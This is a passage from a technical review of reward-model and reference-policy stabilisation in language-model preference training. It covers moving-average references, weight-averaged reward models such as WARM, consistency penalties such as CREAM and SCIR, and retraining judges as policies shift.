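The policy can move far from its starting point even when the lag is stable. Suppose αβλ is 0.1 and the reward keeps pushing with the same force. With a frozen reference, the policy stops where the penalty balances the reward, at the distance it would cover in ten updates without a penalty. With a moving reference and η = 0.9, the lag settles at five updates' worth, but both the policy and the reference keep moving at half the speed of an unpenalised policy. The moving reference slows the policy without limiting its total distance, so after 100 updates the policy is about five times as far from its starting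 point as it could get with a frozen reference.

The extra freedom helped when Zhang and Ba trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on about 40,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The model's average score on six benchmarks was 50.3 per cent with GRPO and a frozen reference, and 52.8 per cent with a moving one. Its chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts was also higher with the moving reference, so the gain didn't come from narrowing the range of answers it tried.

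They also trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine. The average score over seven datasets was 31.2 per cent with a frozen reference and 34.8 per cent with a moving one. It reached 41.6 per cent when they also estimated the penalty more precisely, so the moving reference accounts for about a third of the total gain.

The form of the penalty mattered even more. WARP, an earlier method that also uses a moving-average reference, scored only 10.6 per cent on the search tasks, compared with 5.9 per cent before training. WARP adds up the divergence over the whole answer, so it penalises each token for the divergence of every later token as well as its own. Zhang and Ba penalise each token only for its own divergence, which they consider better suited to long chains of reasoning.

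The reference moved substantially during these runs, so the results test a moving reference, at least over a few hundred steps. Zhang and Ba recommend a momentum of 0.9 to 0.95 and update the reference once every ten iterations, so the starting policy's share of the reference halves every 66 to 135 iterations. The search runs lasted about 300 steps, by which point that share had fallen to 4 per cent at a momentum of 0.9, or 21 per cent at 0.95.

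These results are weaker evidence that a moving reference prevents collapse. Zhang and Ba found that some KL penalty was necessary to prevent collapse when they trained all of the model's weights, but the GRPO runs with a frozen reference also had a KL penalty and already worked, so the moving reference only improved on them.

Known answers also made it fairly safe for the policy to move far from its starting point. But Gao and colleagues found that with a flawed judge, true quality falls once the policy has moved far enough. A moving reference would slow the policy's approach to that point but not stop it.

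Adding a second, weaker penalty against the frozen starting policy would again limit how far the policy can move. In the linear model above, the weaker penalty alone determines that limit. The moving reference affects only how fast the policy reaches it, because the reference catches up once the policy stops.

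## Averaging reward models across training runs and over time

In self-rewarding training, each slow copy is an average of one policy's weights over the course of training. A separate judge can also be an average, and researchers use the term "weight averaging" for two ways of making one. In parallel averaging, developers train several reward models on the same comparisons and average their weights into one judge before the policy starts training. In averaging over time, they average the weights of judges from successive rounds, each trained on newer comparisons.

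Only averaging over time ties a judge to its earlier versions. Averaging across parallel training runs uses nothing from earlier rounds, but it can still make successive judges more alike by removing some of the random error in each.

### Reward models trained in parallel

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) introduced weight averaging for reward models. They took a pretrained language model, fine-tuned it on good summaries and added a scoring head, the final layer that turns the network's internal features into a single number. They first trained this head with the rest of the network frozen, then gave every run the same head.

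From there they trained ten reward models on the same comparisons of summaries. The runs differed in data order, learning rate and dropout rate (the share of activations switched off at random during training), and some started from slightly earlier checkpoints of the fine-tuned model. The final judge is the plain average of the few models that were most accurate on summaries from a new set of policies.

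This works only if the models between two trained judges are also good judges. Ramé and colleagues rely on a property called linear mode connectivity. For two judges with weights φ₁ and φ₂, and any λ between 0 and 1, it requires

Acc((1 − λ)φ₁ + λφ₂) ≥ (1 − λ)Acc(φ₁) + λAcc(φ₂)

where Acc is the share of test pairs that a judge ranks correctly. If one judge gets 75 per cent right and the other 76, the model halfway between them has to get at least 75.5.

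Neural networks don't generally have this property. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves a network's output unchanged, so two networks can do the same computation with their units in a different order. Averaging them would mix unrelated units. Ramé and colleagues note that the property fails for networks trained from scratch, even from the same random starting weights. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network can have it, because fine-tuning moves them only a short distance apart. For models without a common starting point, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that align the hidden units before averaging.

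The runs must also differ, since averaging identical models changes nothing. Ramé and colleagues kept the differences mild, with learning rates that varied by a factor of ten and dropout rates of 5 or 10 per cent.

They also tried averaging two checkpoints from the same run, at steps 8,000 and 10,000. This is the closest their experiments come to testing a slow judge, and it helped less than averaging separate runs. They suggest this is because early checkpoints are too inaccurate and late ones too similar. The data didn't change during the run, so the older checkpoint wasn't out of date.

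### Why averaging weights resists wrong labels

The older alternative is an ensemble, which averages the reward models' scores and so has to run every model on each answer. When Ramé and colleagues compared the two methods on pairs of reward models, both ranked about 76 per cent of the new summaries correctly, and the best and worst results differed by less than a percentage point.

The difference between averaging weights and averaging scores was larger when the researchers swapped the labels of 25 per cent of the training comparisons. A reward model that had memorised none of the swaps would agree with a swapped label only when it made a mistake, or about a quarter of the time. The trained models agreed with between a third and more than half of the swapped labels, so they had memorised many of them. Averaging two models' weights reduced this agreement by up to about 6 percentage points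 compared with averaging their scores. The weight average did slightly worse on the correctly labelled training pairs but up to about 2 points better on summaries from new policies.

Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified network. To use a feature of an answer, such as its length, a judge needs a detector for the feature and a weight for it in the scoring head. Suppose a share p of the runs learn both and the rest learn neither. Averaging the scores of many runs gives the feature p times its full strength. Averaging the networks' weights instead multiplies both the detector and the head's weight by p, so the feature has p² times its full strength.

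Averaging weights keeps 0.81 of the strength of a feature that nine runs in ten learn, but only 0.01 of the strength of a quirk that one run in ten memorises. These figures are the squares of 0.9 and 0.1, the fractions an ensemble would keep, and in a network with L layers the exponent becomes L. This discrepancy between averaging weights and averaging scores, which earlier looked like an approximation error, helps here because different runs tend to memorise different wrong labels.

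But the formula applies equally to correct and incorrect features, so a valid feature that only one run in ten learns also shrinks to 0.01, while a bias that every run learns keeps its full strength. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on length, the average probably will too.

The same arithmetic is less favourable to averaging over time. If the policy finds a new trick that only the newest of four judges penalises, averaging the judges' scores applies a quarter of the penalty, while averaging their weights applies a sixteenth. Averaging weights also reduces old flaws faster. If only the newest judge lacks a certain flaw, the average of scores keeps three quarters of it and the average of weights keeps nine sixteenths. These fractions assume that developers train each judge separately, because successive versions of a single judge differ much less.

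### The 79.4 per cent win rate

Ramé and colleagues first used the averaged judge to pick the best of many summaries. Its choices won up to 92.5 per cent of comparisons with randomly chosen summaries, and no other judge's choices beat those of the six-model average.

They then trained policies by reinforcement learning and scored them with a larger "control" reward model. The scores rose and later collapsed, the usual pattern of overoptimisation. Averaging more reward models generally raised the peak and delayed the collapse, but going from six to ten only delayed the collapse, perhaps because the last four models were less accurate. The best KL penalty was weaker with an averaged reward model, because the policy could move further before its quality fell.

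According to the abstract, a policy trained with WARM won 79.4 per cent of comparisons against a policy trained with a single reward model. The WARM policy was trained for 3,500 steps on the average of the six best of ten reward models, and the other policy was trained for 3,000 steps on the best of the ten. The second policy is a fairly strong baseline, since a developer who trained only one reward model would usually get a worse one than the best of ten.

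But the same large language model, PaLM-L, judged the policies' outputs and labelled the comparisons used to train the reward models. The figure therefore measures how well the policies matched PaLM-L's preferences, though its labels are reportedly about as good as people's. The 3,500-step policy also had the highest win rate against the starting policy, 99.8 per cent. If the policy it was compared with was not at its best after 3,000 steps, part of the gap comes from the choice of checkpoint.

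The win rate is also weak evidence that averaging weights beats averaging scores, because Ramé and colleagues only had enough computing power to test ensembles of two models. But when both methods used two models, the weight average earned clearly higher control scores than the ensemble.

These experiments show that a better judge can delay overoptimisation. But in all of them the judge stayed fixed while the policy trained, so they don't test what happens when the judge changes.

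Parallel averaging could still steady a judge that developers retrain. If the runs have independent random errors, averaging six of them cuts the variance of each new judge to a sixth. A moving average needs an update rate of 2/7 to do the same, and it then trails a steadily moving judge by 2.5 updates. The parallel average has no lag, but it takes six times as much training. *UMM-RM* (2025) uses a related approach within one reward model, training several parallel sub-networks, called experts, and then merging them into one by a weighted average. According to the paper, this should reduce variance if the experts make different errors, but it may increase bias.

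### Averaging judges from successive rounds

Wolf and colleagues tested averaging over time in their four-round experiment, which used a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human annotators. The policy had 410 million parameters and the judges had 70 million, or 160 million in a further test. In each round, the annotator model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new judge on these labels, always starting from the same base model, before training the policy for 6,000 steps.

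They tried several ways to carry information from earlier rounds into the judge. In the main comparison, the policy restarted from its original fine-tuned version each round. By the fourth round, the options were:

| Source of the reward | Comparisons used | Quality of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Latest judge, trained on the latest round | 1,000 | Much better than after round one |
| Latest judge, trained on a sample from all rounds | 1,000 | Slightly better than with the latest round only |
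| Latest judge, trained on all rounds | 4,000 | Best |
| Average of four judges' weights | 1,000 per judge | No clear gain over the latest judge |
| Average of four judges' scores | 1,000 per judge | No clear gain at 70 million parameters, close to the best at 160 million |
| Lowest of four judges' scores | 1,000 per judge | No clear gain at 70 million parameters, close to the best at 160 million |

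Retraining the judge mattered more than how Wolf and colleagues combined the judges. In the first round, quality fell below zero on the large model's scale once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200. By the fourth round, quality stayed above zero with every option in the table. Training on all past comparisons helped most at divergences between 50 and 200. Improvement levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four, whichever method they used.

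The comparison between averaging and the latest judge is less precise than the others, so a small benefit from averaging could easily have gone unnoticed. Wolf and colleagues ran eight random seeds for every configuration except the baseline, the latest judge trained on the latest round, which had four because of limited computing power.

Most of the gain from training on all past comparisons probably came from having more data, so it is weak evidence for anchoring a judge to its past. The sampled option also drew on every round, but with 1,000 comparisons in total it was only slightly better than using the latest round.

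Averaging four judges also uses 4,000 comparisons, but less effectively. One possible reason is that each judge learns how a feature such as length affects quality only near the answers it was trained on. Suppose the ideal answer has 300 words, and the policy's answers have about 100 words in the first round, 200 in the second, 300 in the third and 400 in the fourth. For an extra 100 words, the four judges might change the score by +2, +1, 0 and −1. The average is +0.5, so the averaged judge still rewards longer answers when the policy's answers are already 100 words too long. A single judge trained on all four rounds could learn that quality peaks at 300 words.

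The restarts should have made old judges more useful than this example suggests, because a policy reset to its original version each round goes back to writing the kind of answer the first judge was trained on. Even so, averaging brought no clear gain.

A uniform average also responds more slowly with every round, because the newest of k judges has a weight of only 1/k. A correction that first appears in the fifth judge and persists makes up half of the average by the eighth round, but one that first appears in the 21st takes until the 40th. An exponential moving average, by contrast, has the same half-life throughout training. *TPMM-DPO* (2026), on merging models in repeated rounds of direct preference optimisation, favours unequal weights that reflect each model's quality.

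Taking the lowest score avoids this dilution. If only the newest judge penalises a trick, its low score counts in full, however many older judges there are. But an old judge that scores an answer too low also keeps its full influence for as long as it remains in the set. The judges' scales matter too, since a judge whose scores are all five points higher than the others' would hardly ever supply the minimum.

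The judges with 160 million parameters did better than the smaller ones with every method. Taking the average or the minimum of the judges' scores gained the most from the larger size, and both came close to the result of training on all past comparisons. Wolf and colleagues don't list weight averaging among the methods that gained most, so the evidence for combining larger judges is mainly about methods that run every judge.

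They also applied a moving average to the policy, starting each round from a mixture of the previous round's starting and final weights. Average quality improved steadily, but runs that had badly overoptimised did not recover, and restarting from the original policy still worked better.

### Whether the scoring heads matched

Ramé and colleagues gave all their reward models the same trained scoring head, whereas Wolf and colleagues started theirs from random values. Wolf and colleagues say that every judge began from the same base model, but not whether it also began with the same random head. If each round used a new random head, averaging the weights could have damaged the judge.

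In a simple model, training leaves each judge's random head unchanged and only adjusts the features to suit it. Four independent random heads point in almost unrelated directions, so each judge's features suit its own head and not the other three. Averaging the four judges' weights therefore keeps only a quarter of what they learned, whereas averaging their scores keeps all of it. Weight averaging reduces the arbitrary scores that the heads gave before training only by half, so what the averaged judge has learned is half as strong, relative to those scores, as in a single judge.

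The results suggest that mismatched heads did not seriously harm weight averaging. It performed about as well as the ensemble, which doesn't need matching heads, although the two differed somewhat at middling KL divergences. Mismatched heads also couldn't explain why the ensemble of small judges failed to beat the latest judge.

### Why parallel averaging helped more

The two sets of results are compatible because the averaged models differed from one another for different reasons in each study. Ramé and colleagues trained all their reward models on the same comparisons, so much of the variation between the models was random, and averaging reduces random error. Wolf and colleagues trained their judges on answers from different policies. The older judges were also out of date, and including them in the average carries their errors into the reward.

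Suppose each judge has an independent random error with variance v, and is out of date by a further b for every round since its training. The newest judge has an expected squared error of v. Averaging k judges reduces the random part to v/k, but on average the judges are out of date by (k − 1)b/2. The average is more accurate than the newest judge only if

b² < 4v / (k(k − 1))

With four judges, averaging helps only if b is less than 58 per cent of the typical random error. With ten, b has to be less than 21 per cent. For parallel runs b is zero, so in this model averaging always helps.

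Other differences between the experiments may matter too. Ramé and colleagues dropped their least accurate models, while Wolf and colleagues kept every judge. The baselines also differed, because a new judge in Wolf and colleagues' fourth round had already been trained on answers from a policy that exploited the previous judge. That training may have corrected errors that averaging would otherwise have reduced.

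Developers could combine the approaches by training several judges in each round on all the comparisons so far and averaging only that round's judges. This would reduce random error without including outdated judges, but neither study tested it.

### What developers report using

The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists several sources of reward, including weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback, the results of running code, and known answers to mathematics problems. The Gemma team at Google DeepMind cites WARM and says it used an improved version, without describing the improvement. The citation suggests that the team averaged models from parallel training runs, but the report doesn't give the number of models or explain what happened to the reward model between rounds.

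In preliminary ratings by human users, the model's 27-billion-parameter version scored 118 Elo points above its Gemma 2 counterpart, which corresponds to winning about 66 per cent of comparisons. It is unclear how much the averaging contributed to this gain, because the team also changed the architecture, the training data and several other parts of the training. Its tests of individual components concentrate on the architecture and vision, not on the reward models.

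*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta averaged models at three stages: reward modelling, fine-tuning on example answers and direct preference optimisation. At each stage, the models came from experiments with different versions of the data or different training settings. This is closer to parallel averaging than to averaging over time, since the report doesn't mention including reward models from earlier rounds. The report also doesn't isolate the effect of averaging the reward models.

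Over six rounds, Meta trained Llama 3's reward model on all the preference data available at the time, as in Wolf and colleagues' most successful option, so each new reward model shared data with the earlier ones. Direct preference optimisation used mainly the latest batches. Meta also discarded comparisons in which annotators saw little difference between the answers, which are the ones successive reward models are most likely to rank differently. However, Meta used the reward model to pick the best of typically 10 to 30 answers to each prompt for the policy to train on, not to supply rewards for reinforcement learning.

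These reports describe the training methods that developers kept. A team that tried averaging its reward models over time and saw no benefit would have little reason to mention it, so the absence of averaging from a report is weak evidence either way.

Developers still average checkpoints over time when training base models. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes averaging the last six checkpoints of pretraining, with more weight on the later ones. The checkpoints were about 1.6 billion tokens apart, close enough that the average was consistently better than any one of them. A base model's checkpoints all learn to predict text, but a judge from an earlier round may have learned to score answers that the policy no longer writes.

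## Penalties on disagreement with earlier judges

A divergence penalty limits how far a new judge moves from an earlier one during training, whereas averaging combines judges after they have trained. The penalty's effect depends on whether it compares the two judges' weights, their scores or their rankings of the same answers. Developers can also limit change less directly by keeping some of the old training data.

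### Comparing weights

The simplest penalty is the squared distance between the new weights and the old ones. Near its minimum, the loss on the new data is roughly a parabola, so for a single weight φ the total loss is

(h/2)(φ − φ*)² + (λ/2)(φ − φ_old)²

Here φ* is the value that best fits the new data, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The curvature h measures how strongly the data favour φ* over nearby values. The total is lowest where its derivative, h(φ − φ*) + λ(φ − φ_old), is zero, which gives

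φ = φ_old + h/(h + λ) × (φ* − φ_old)

If each new judge becomes the anchor for the next, the penalty produces an exponential moving average of the successive best fits, with an update rate of h/(h + λ). If the first judge is always the anchor, the correction never exceeds that fraction, so with λ = 9 and h = 1 the judge would permanently keep nine tenths of a flaw.

An ordinary moving average slows the judge equally in every direction, but how much the penalty slows it depends on the data. With λ = 9, each update moves the judge a tenth of the way to φ* in directions where h is 1, giving a half-life of about 7 updates, but only about a thousandth of the way where h is 0.01, giving a half-life of more than 600 updates.

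That is sensible if weak data are mostly noise. The earlier formula for the best update rate weights each estimate by its precision, the inverse of its variance. If the new data have precision h, the rate h/(h + λ) is best when λ equals the precision of the old judge's value. The penalty should therefore be stronger for weights that the old judge had estimated more precisely, but the squared distance applies the same λ to every weight.

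Weak data may also concern something rare and important. Suppose every comparison provides evidence about length, but only one in a hundred includes an invented quotation, and the new labels show that the judge is wrong about both. After ten updates with λ = 9, the judge has made 65 per cent of the correction for length but only 1 per cent of that for quotations.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced elastic weight consolidation in 2017 to stop a network forgetting an old task as it learns a new one. The method adapts the penalty to each weight by multiplying λ by the Fisher information F, which measures how strongly the old data determined that weight. The judge therefore moves a share h/(h + λF) of the way. If the old data contained almost no invented quotations (F = 0.01) and the new data contain many (h = 1), the judge moves 92 per cent of the way at once. If the old and new data are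 equally informative about every weight, the share is 1/(1 + λ) for all of them, and the method acts like an ordinary moving average.

Short training has much the same effect as the simple penalty. Ten steps of gradient descent from the old weights, at a learning rate of 0.01, move the judge 9.6 per cent of the way where h is 1 and 0.1 per cent where h is 0.01. A developer who briefly updates an old judge on new data therefore already keeps it close to its old weights.

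A penalty can also be safer than a moving average in a feedback loop. In the earlier corrective model, an averaging time of 10 made each cycle of padding about 2.6 times the size of the one before, because the newest judge changed faster than the slow one the policy trained on. With a penalty there is only one judge. If the penalty cuts each of that judge's corrections to a tenth, each cycle is about 0.2 per cent of the size of the last.

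### Comparing scores

Two judges with similar weights can score some answers quite differently, so it is more direct to penalise differences in their outputs. Comparing Bradley–Terry probabilities is better than comparing raw scores, because only the gaps between scores matter. Training the new judge to reproduce the old judge's probabilities is a form of distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs.

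Say that people choose A over B with frequency p_data, that the old judge predicted p_old, and that the loss includes κ times the KL divergence between the old and new predictions. A judge flexible enough to fit each pair separately then settles at

p = (p_data + κ × p_old) / (1 + κ)

This is a moving average of probabilities, with the same update rate, 1/(1 + κ), for every pair. In the Mont Blanc example, suppose the old judge predicts that 60 per cent of people prefer the long answer, but only 40 per cent do in the new labels. With κ = 9, the new judge predicts 58 per cent, and the prediction doesn't fall below 50 per cent until the seventh update.

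The effect depends on which answers developers use to compute the penalty. If they use an earlier policy's answers, the judge has to keep its old verdicts on those but can learn fairly freely about new ones. If they use the current policy's answers, the penalty delays corrections on the very answers the policy is training on.

Self-rewarding training may have no new labels to counterbalance the penalty. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *CREAM* that a model trained only to reproduce its predecessor's preferences can get a perfect score by staying the same. Their method uses the previous judge to decide how much to trust the current one.

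### CREAM and agreement between rankings

CREAM stands for consistency regularised self-rewarding language model. The judge is the log-ratio reward implicit in direct preference optimisation, with the starting model as the reference. Each round has five steps:

1. The current model writes five answers to each prompt.
2. The current model and the previous one each rank the five answers.
3. The program computes Kendall's tau for each prompt. This is the number of answer pairs that both models rank the same way, minus the number they rank differently, divided by the total of ten.
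4. It converts tau into an agreement rate, (tau + 1)/2, and averages this over all prompts to get a single number C.
5. The model trains on the answers that it ranked best and worst, with a label that gives the best answer a probability of C instead of 1.

If two rankings of five answers differ only in the order of two neighbours, nine pairs agree and one doesn't, so tau is 0.8 and the agreement rate is 0.9.

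For a score gap g between the best and worst answers, the loss is

−C log σ(g) − (1 − C) log σ(−g)

where σ(g) is the Bradley–Terry probability for a gap of g. The loss is lowest when σ(g) equals C. Ordinary preference training keeps widening the gap, whereas CREAM with C = 0.92 stops at a gap of 2.4. Nothing in the loss pulls the new judge's verdicts towards the old judge's. Disagreement only makes the labels less certain, and it does so for every pair in the dataset, including those on which the two judges agree.

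Wang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3 and Llama-2 models with about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 3,400 human-annotated examples and then ran two rounds of self-rewarding training. The table gives the final accuracy, averaged over five sets of questions on science, common sense and school mathematics:

| Method | Llama-3 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 80.24 | 49.35 |
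| Self-rewarding, unregularised | 80.71 | 40.08 |
| Self-rewarding with a KL-like penalty | 81.81 | 48.08 |
| Labels softened at a fixed rate | 81.29 | 49.95 |
| CREAM | 83.37 | 50.51 |
| External reward model | 82.12 | 59.35 |

The KL-like penalty squares the difference between the two answers' changes in probability relative to the reference model. It therefore penalises any preference between the answers, whether or not the previous judge had the same one.

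CREAM helped Llama-2 mainly by preventing damage. Unregularised training lowered the model's score by 9 points, while CREAM raised it by about 1. The score of a 13-billion-parameter version also fell without regularisation, from 55.41 to 49.33, and rose to 57.46 with CREAM. But the smaller Llama-2 gained much more from a better judge than from a more consistent one. With an external reward model, supplemented with the correct answers to the training questions, it scored almost 9 points higher than with CREAM.

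CREAM's gains don't seem to come simply from training less hard. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the ordinary loss by 0.25, Llama-3 finished at 81.32. Averaging the scores of three judges, trained in each round at different learning rates, gave 81.34.

### How much the agreement rate explains

Whether measuring agreement caused the improvement is less clear. Because CREAM uses one rate for the whole dataset, its first round is equivalent to softening the labels at a fixed rate. The search for a fixed rate covered 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, yet the fixed-rate version scored 80.89 after the first round, compared with CREAM's 81.72. Unless the search selected a much worse rate than CREAM's, nearly identical methods differed by 0.8 points. The accuracies have no error bars, so differences of that size may be due to chance.

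CREAM's rationale suggests that softening only the disputed labels should work even better. Wang and colleagues tried this by giving each prompt its own agreement rate instead of using a single rate for all of them, and Llama-3's final score fell from 83.37 to 82.24. They attribute the single rate's advantage to its lower variance, which is plausible, since a rate based on ten pairs is a noisy estimate. They also tried leaving the labels alone wherever agreement exceeded a threshold. The score was 82.27 with a threshold of 0.5 and 83.38 with a threshold of 0.9, which exempts only the prompts whose answers both models ranked identically. At best, softening only the disputed labels did as well as softening all of them, so the results don't settle whether CREAM works by picking out bad labels or by making the model less confident in general.

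The first round's agreement rate is also in doubt, because the paper gives it as 0.73 in one place and 0.39 in a breakdown of the training samples. Unregularised self-rewarding also had a rate of 0.39 in that round, and both methods start from the same two models. Wang and colleagues consider 0.39 acceptable, but with their loss any rate below 0.5 trains the model to prefer the answer it ranked last.

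A rate below 0.5 means that the judges disagree more often than two random rankings would. This may be partly due to how CREAM handles the first round. In that round, the previous model is the starting model, which would score every answer zero under the usual formula, so CREAM ranks the answers by that model's log-probability instead. The current judge's score subtracts the same log-probability. An answer to which the starting model assigns a high probability therefore tends to rank high with the previous judge and low with the current one, whatever its quality.

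The longer runs are the best evidence for CREAM. Wang and colleagues continued the Llama-3 experiment to six iterations, counting the initial fine-tuning as the first:

| | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unregularised | 80.99 | 80.71 | 79.32 | 75.55 | 68.59 |
| Accuracy, CREAM | 81.72 | 83.37 | 83.65 | 83.08 | 82.73 |
| Agreement rate, CREAM | 0.39 or 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

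Unregularised training lost 12.4 points from its peak, and CREAM lost 0.9. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. CREAM's accuracy was also falling slowly by the end, so these runs show that CREAM delays the decline by at least several rounds, but not that it stops the decline.

### Whether agreement means that a verdict is right

The argument for trusting agreement between judges is that they should give the same verdict every time one answer is clearly better. When two answers are about equally good, noise in training will flip the verdict from one round to the next. The pairs on which judges disagree are therefore the ones from which the model has least to learn.

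Successive judges share most of their errors, which weakens these penalties. In the third iteration, CREAM's judges agreed on 92 per cent of pairs, compared with 46 per cent for unregularised training. But their accuracy at ranking answers was at most 70 per cent on each of Wang and colleagues' two test sets.

Suppose two judges are each right about 70 per cent of pairs and agree on 92 per cent. Exactly one of them is right on the other 8 per cent, so both are right on 66 per cent and both are wrong on 26 per cent. A verdict they agree on is correct 72 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 70 per cent for either judge alone. If their errors were independent, they would agree on only 58 per cent of pairs, and 84 per cent of those shared verdicts would be correct.

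As the judges become more alike, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, which is a problem for any method that encourages agreement with earlier judges. CREAM also treats high agreement as a reason to trust the labels, so it softens them less as agreement becomes less informative.

An independent second judge should help, and in one case it did. Wang and colleagues used the external reward model instead of the previous model as the second judge in the first round, while the current model still supplied the labels. Llama-2's average accuracy rose from 48.8 to 50.2 per cent. Llama-3's hardly changed, going from 81.7 to 81.6 per cent.

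A preference for longer answers is the obvious example of a shared bias. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with ordinary self-rewarding for three rounds, using a prompted judge. The model's answers grew by 85 per cent, and its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 16.1 to 28.4 per cent. The length-adjusted win rate, however, rose from 23.5 to 26.7 per cent in the first round and then fell back to 24.0. If every version of the judge favoured longer answers, as this pattern suggests, comparing each version with the previous one would not have revealed the bias.

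The opposite case is a true correction that the old judge would reject. Suppose new human labels train the judge to stop rewarding padding, which reverses its verdict on a fifth of all pairs. CREAM's single rate would be about 0.8, so the model would still learn the correction, but the labels on all pairs would be softer. A separate rate for each pair would be much worse, because the rate would be 0 on the corrected pairs and the model would train towards the old judge's verdicts.

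How far to trust a changed verdict depends on how much the judge has improved. If an update flips a share f of the verdicts and raises accuracy by a, the share of flips that are corrections is

(1 + a/f)/2

In the last round of Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding experiment, the judge's agreement with human rankings rose by 1.3 points. If 10 per cent of its verdicts flipped in that round, only 56.5 per cent of the flips were corrections, and softening those labels almost to 50–50 would have been reasonable. If agreement had risen by 8 points with the same number of flips, 90 per cent would have been corrections, and a penalty on change would mostly have suppressed improvements.

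Disagreement with earlier judges is therefore a better warning when the current judge has had no new information to learn from, as in self-rewarding training without outside labels, the setting CREAM was designed for. When developers have just added new human comparisons, the verdicts on which the current and earlier judges disagree may be the most valuable ones.

### Comparing two judges inside one model

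The self-consistent internal rewards (SCIR) method of Zhou and colleagues also rewards agreement, but between two judges that exist at the same time. One is the model prompted to say which of two answers is better, and the other is the implicit reward that CREAM uses. In ordinary self-rewarding training, the two disagreed on 50 to 52 per cent of new pairs, about the rate expected by chance.

SCIR trains each judge towards the other's prediction whenever the other is more than 70 per cent confident. An extra term rewards confidence, since the judges could otherwise agree by calling every pair a tie. The policy then trains only on pairs where the two judges pick the same winner.

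Over three rounds, SCIR raised Mistral-7B's length-adjusted win rate from 10.8 to 24.9 per cent. Ordinary self-rewarding ended at 10.7 per cent and training with an external reward model at 15.9. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the last round without training the judges to agree, the win rate was 22.7 per cent, and when they instead removed the rule that selects pairs by agreement, it was 22.4. Each part added 2 to 3 points in that round.

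On a benchmark of human-checked preferences, verdicts the two judges agreed on were more accurate than either judge's verdicts overall, so their errors differed enough for agreement to be somewhat informative. Both judges were still biased towards long answers, so Zhou and colleagues had to subtract a term proportional to length from the judges' predictions.

SCIR doesn't slow changes in the reward. It has no older judge to compare with, so both judges' verdicts can change together from one update to the next. It could be combined with a penalty on change, but its results don't show whether such a penalty would help.

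### Continuing to train an old judge

Training on the old data along with the new can keep a judge close to its earlier version without comparing their outputs. If the old judge fitted its training data well, the loss on those data is lowest near φ_old and rises by about (F/2)(φ − φ_old)² as the weight moves away. Elastic weight consolidation uses this approximation as a penalty, so it has nearly the same effect as including the old data. If the old and new data are equally informative, the judge moves halfway from φ_old to the weight that best fits the new data.

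A penalty on disagreement preserves the old judge's mistakes along with its correct verdicts. If the old comparisons are kept as training data instead, the new judge can learn from the same evidence and correct those mistakes. This may be one reason why pooling comparisons from every round worked well for Wolf and colleagues. The advantage is smaller if an earlier judge labelled the comparisons, because the labels then contain its mistakes too.

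Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how much a judge's old training is worth when the answers change. They collected answers to Olympiad-style mathematics problems from two groups of language models: older ones that solved 17 to 26 per cent of the problems, and mostly newer ones that solved 42 to 50 per cent. Each test pair had one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one. The table shows differences in accuracy, in percentage points, for judges trained by direct preference optimisation:

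| Comparison | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Mistral-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge: new answers against old answers | −5.5 | −1.6 | −3.2 |
| On new answers: old judge against new judge | −7.0 | −4.3 | −4.4 |
| On new answers: old judge with further training against new judge | −3.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| On old answers: new judge against old judge | +0.2 | +0.7 | −2.3 |

The "old" judge trained only on older models' answers, and the "new" judge only on newer models' answers. Further training means continuing to train the old judge on only the newer answers.

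Continuing from the old weights closed most of the gap for two of the judges and about half of it for Llama. Starting from old weights may have caused the remaining 3.3-point gap, as expected from the analysis of short training, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

The last row weakens the case for a strong anchor. A judge that had never trained on old answers did about as well on them as the old judge, except with Mistral-24B, where it scored 2.3 points lower. In this setting the judge had little old knowledge to lose, and failing to update was the larger risk.

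It is unclear how well the judges that were trained further kept their accuracy on old answers. Singh and colleagues report changes of +0.7, −1.1 and −1.7 points relative to the old judges, but their other figures imply gains of about 1.1, 3.1 and 1.3 points. Rounding can't explain the difference for Ministral and Mistral.

No policy was trained on these judges' scores either. During reinforcement learning, a policy can return to a kind of answer that earlier judges had learned to score low, and a judge that is no longer trained on such answers may reward them again.

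### Keeping a policy's old answers as negatives

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* tests retained data in a loop where the policy does respond to the judge. The judge is a discriminator that compares a student's answers with a teacher's. The researchers keep a pool of the latest 4,096 comparisons, which covers 16 training steps, and draw half of each batch of 256 from it. Each old student answer stays paired with its prompt and the teacher's answer. Only the discriminator trains on the pool, while the student still learns from its own latest answers.

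The paper proves that a perfectly trained discriminator scores an answer by

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

plus a constant for each prompt. The student's probability here is an average over the answers in the discriminator's training data, so the pool changes the reward itself as well as the noise in it. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and B 20 per cent, while the student does the reverse. Without a pool, the discriminator scores A above B by 2.8. If the student gave each answer half the time in the pooled data, the average is 35 per cent A and 65 per cent B, and the gap falls to 2.0. The student still moves towards A, but less abruptly.

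The lag can also point the reward in the wrong direction. If the student overshoots and gives A 95 per cent of the time, a discriminator without a pool would prefer B by 1.6, which pushes the student back towards the teacher. A discriminator with the same pool of older answers, split evenly between A and B, would still prefer A by 0.4. The error is temporary because the pool soon fills with the student's newer answers. Counting the fresh half of each batch, the average comparison is only about four steps old, similar to the lag of a moving average with τ = 0.2.

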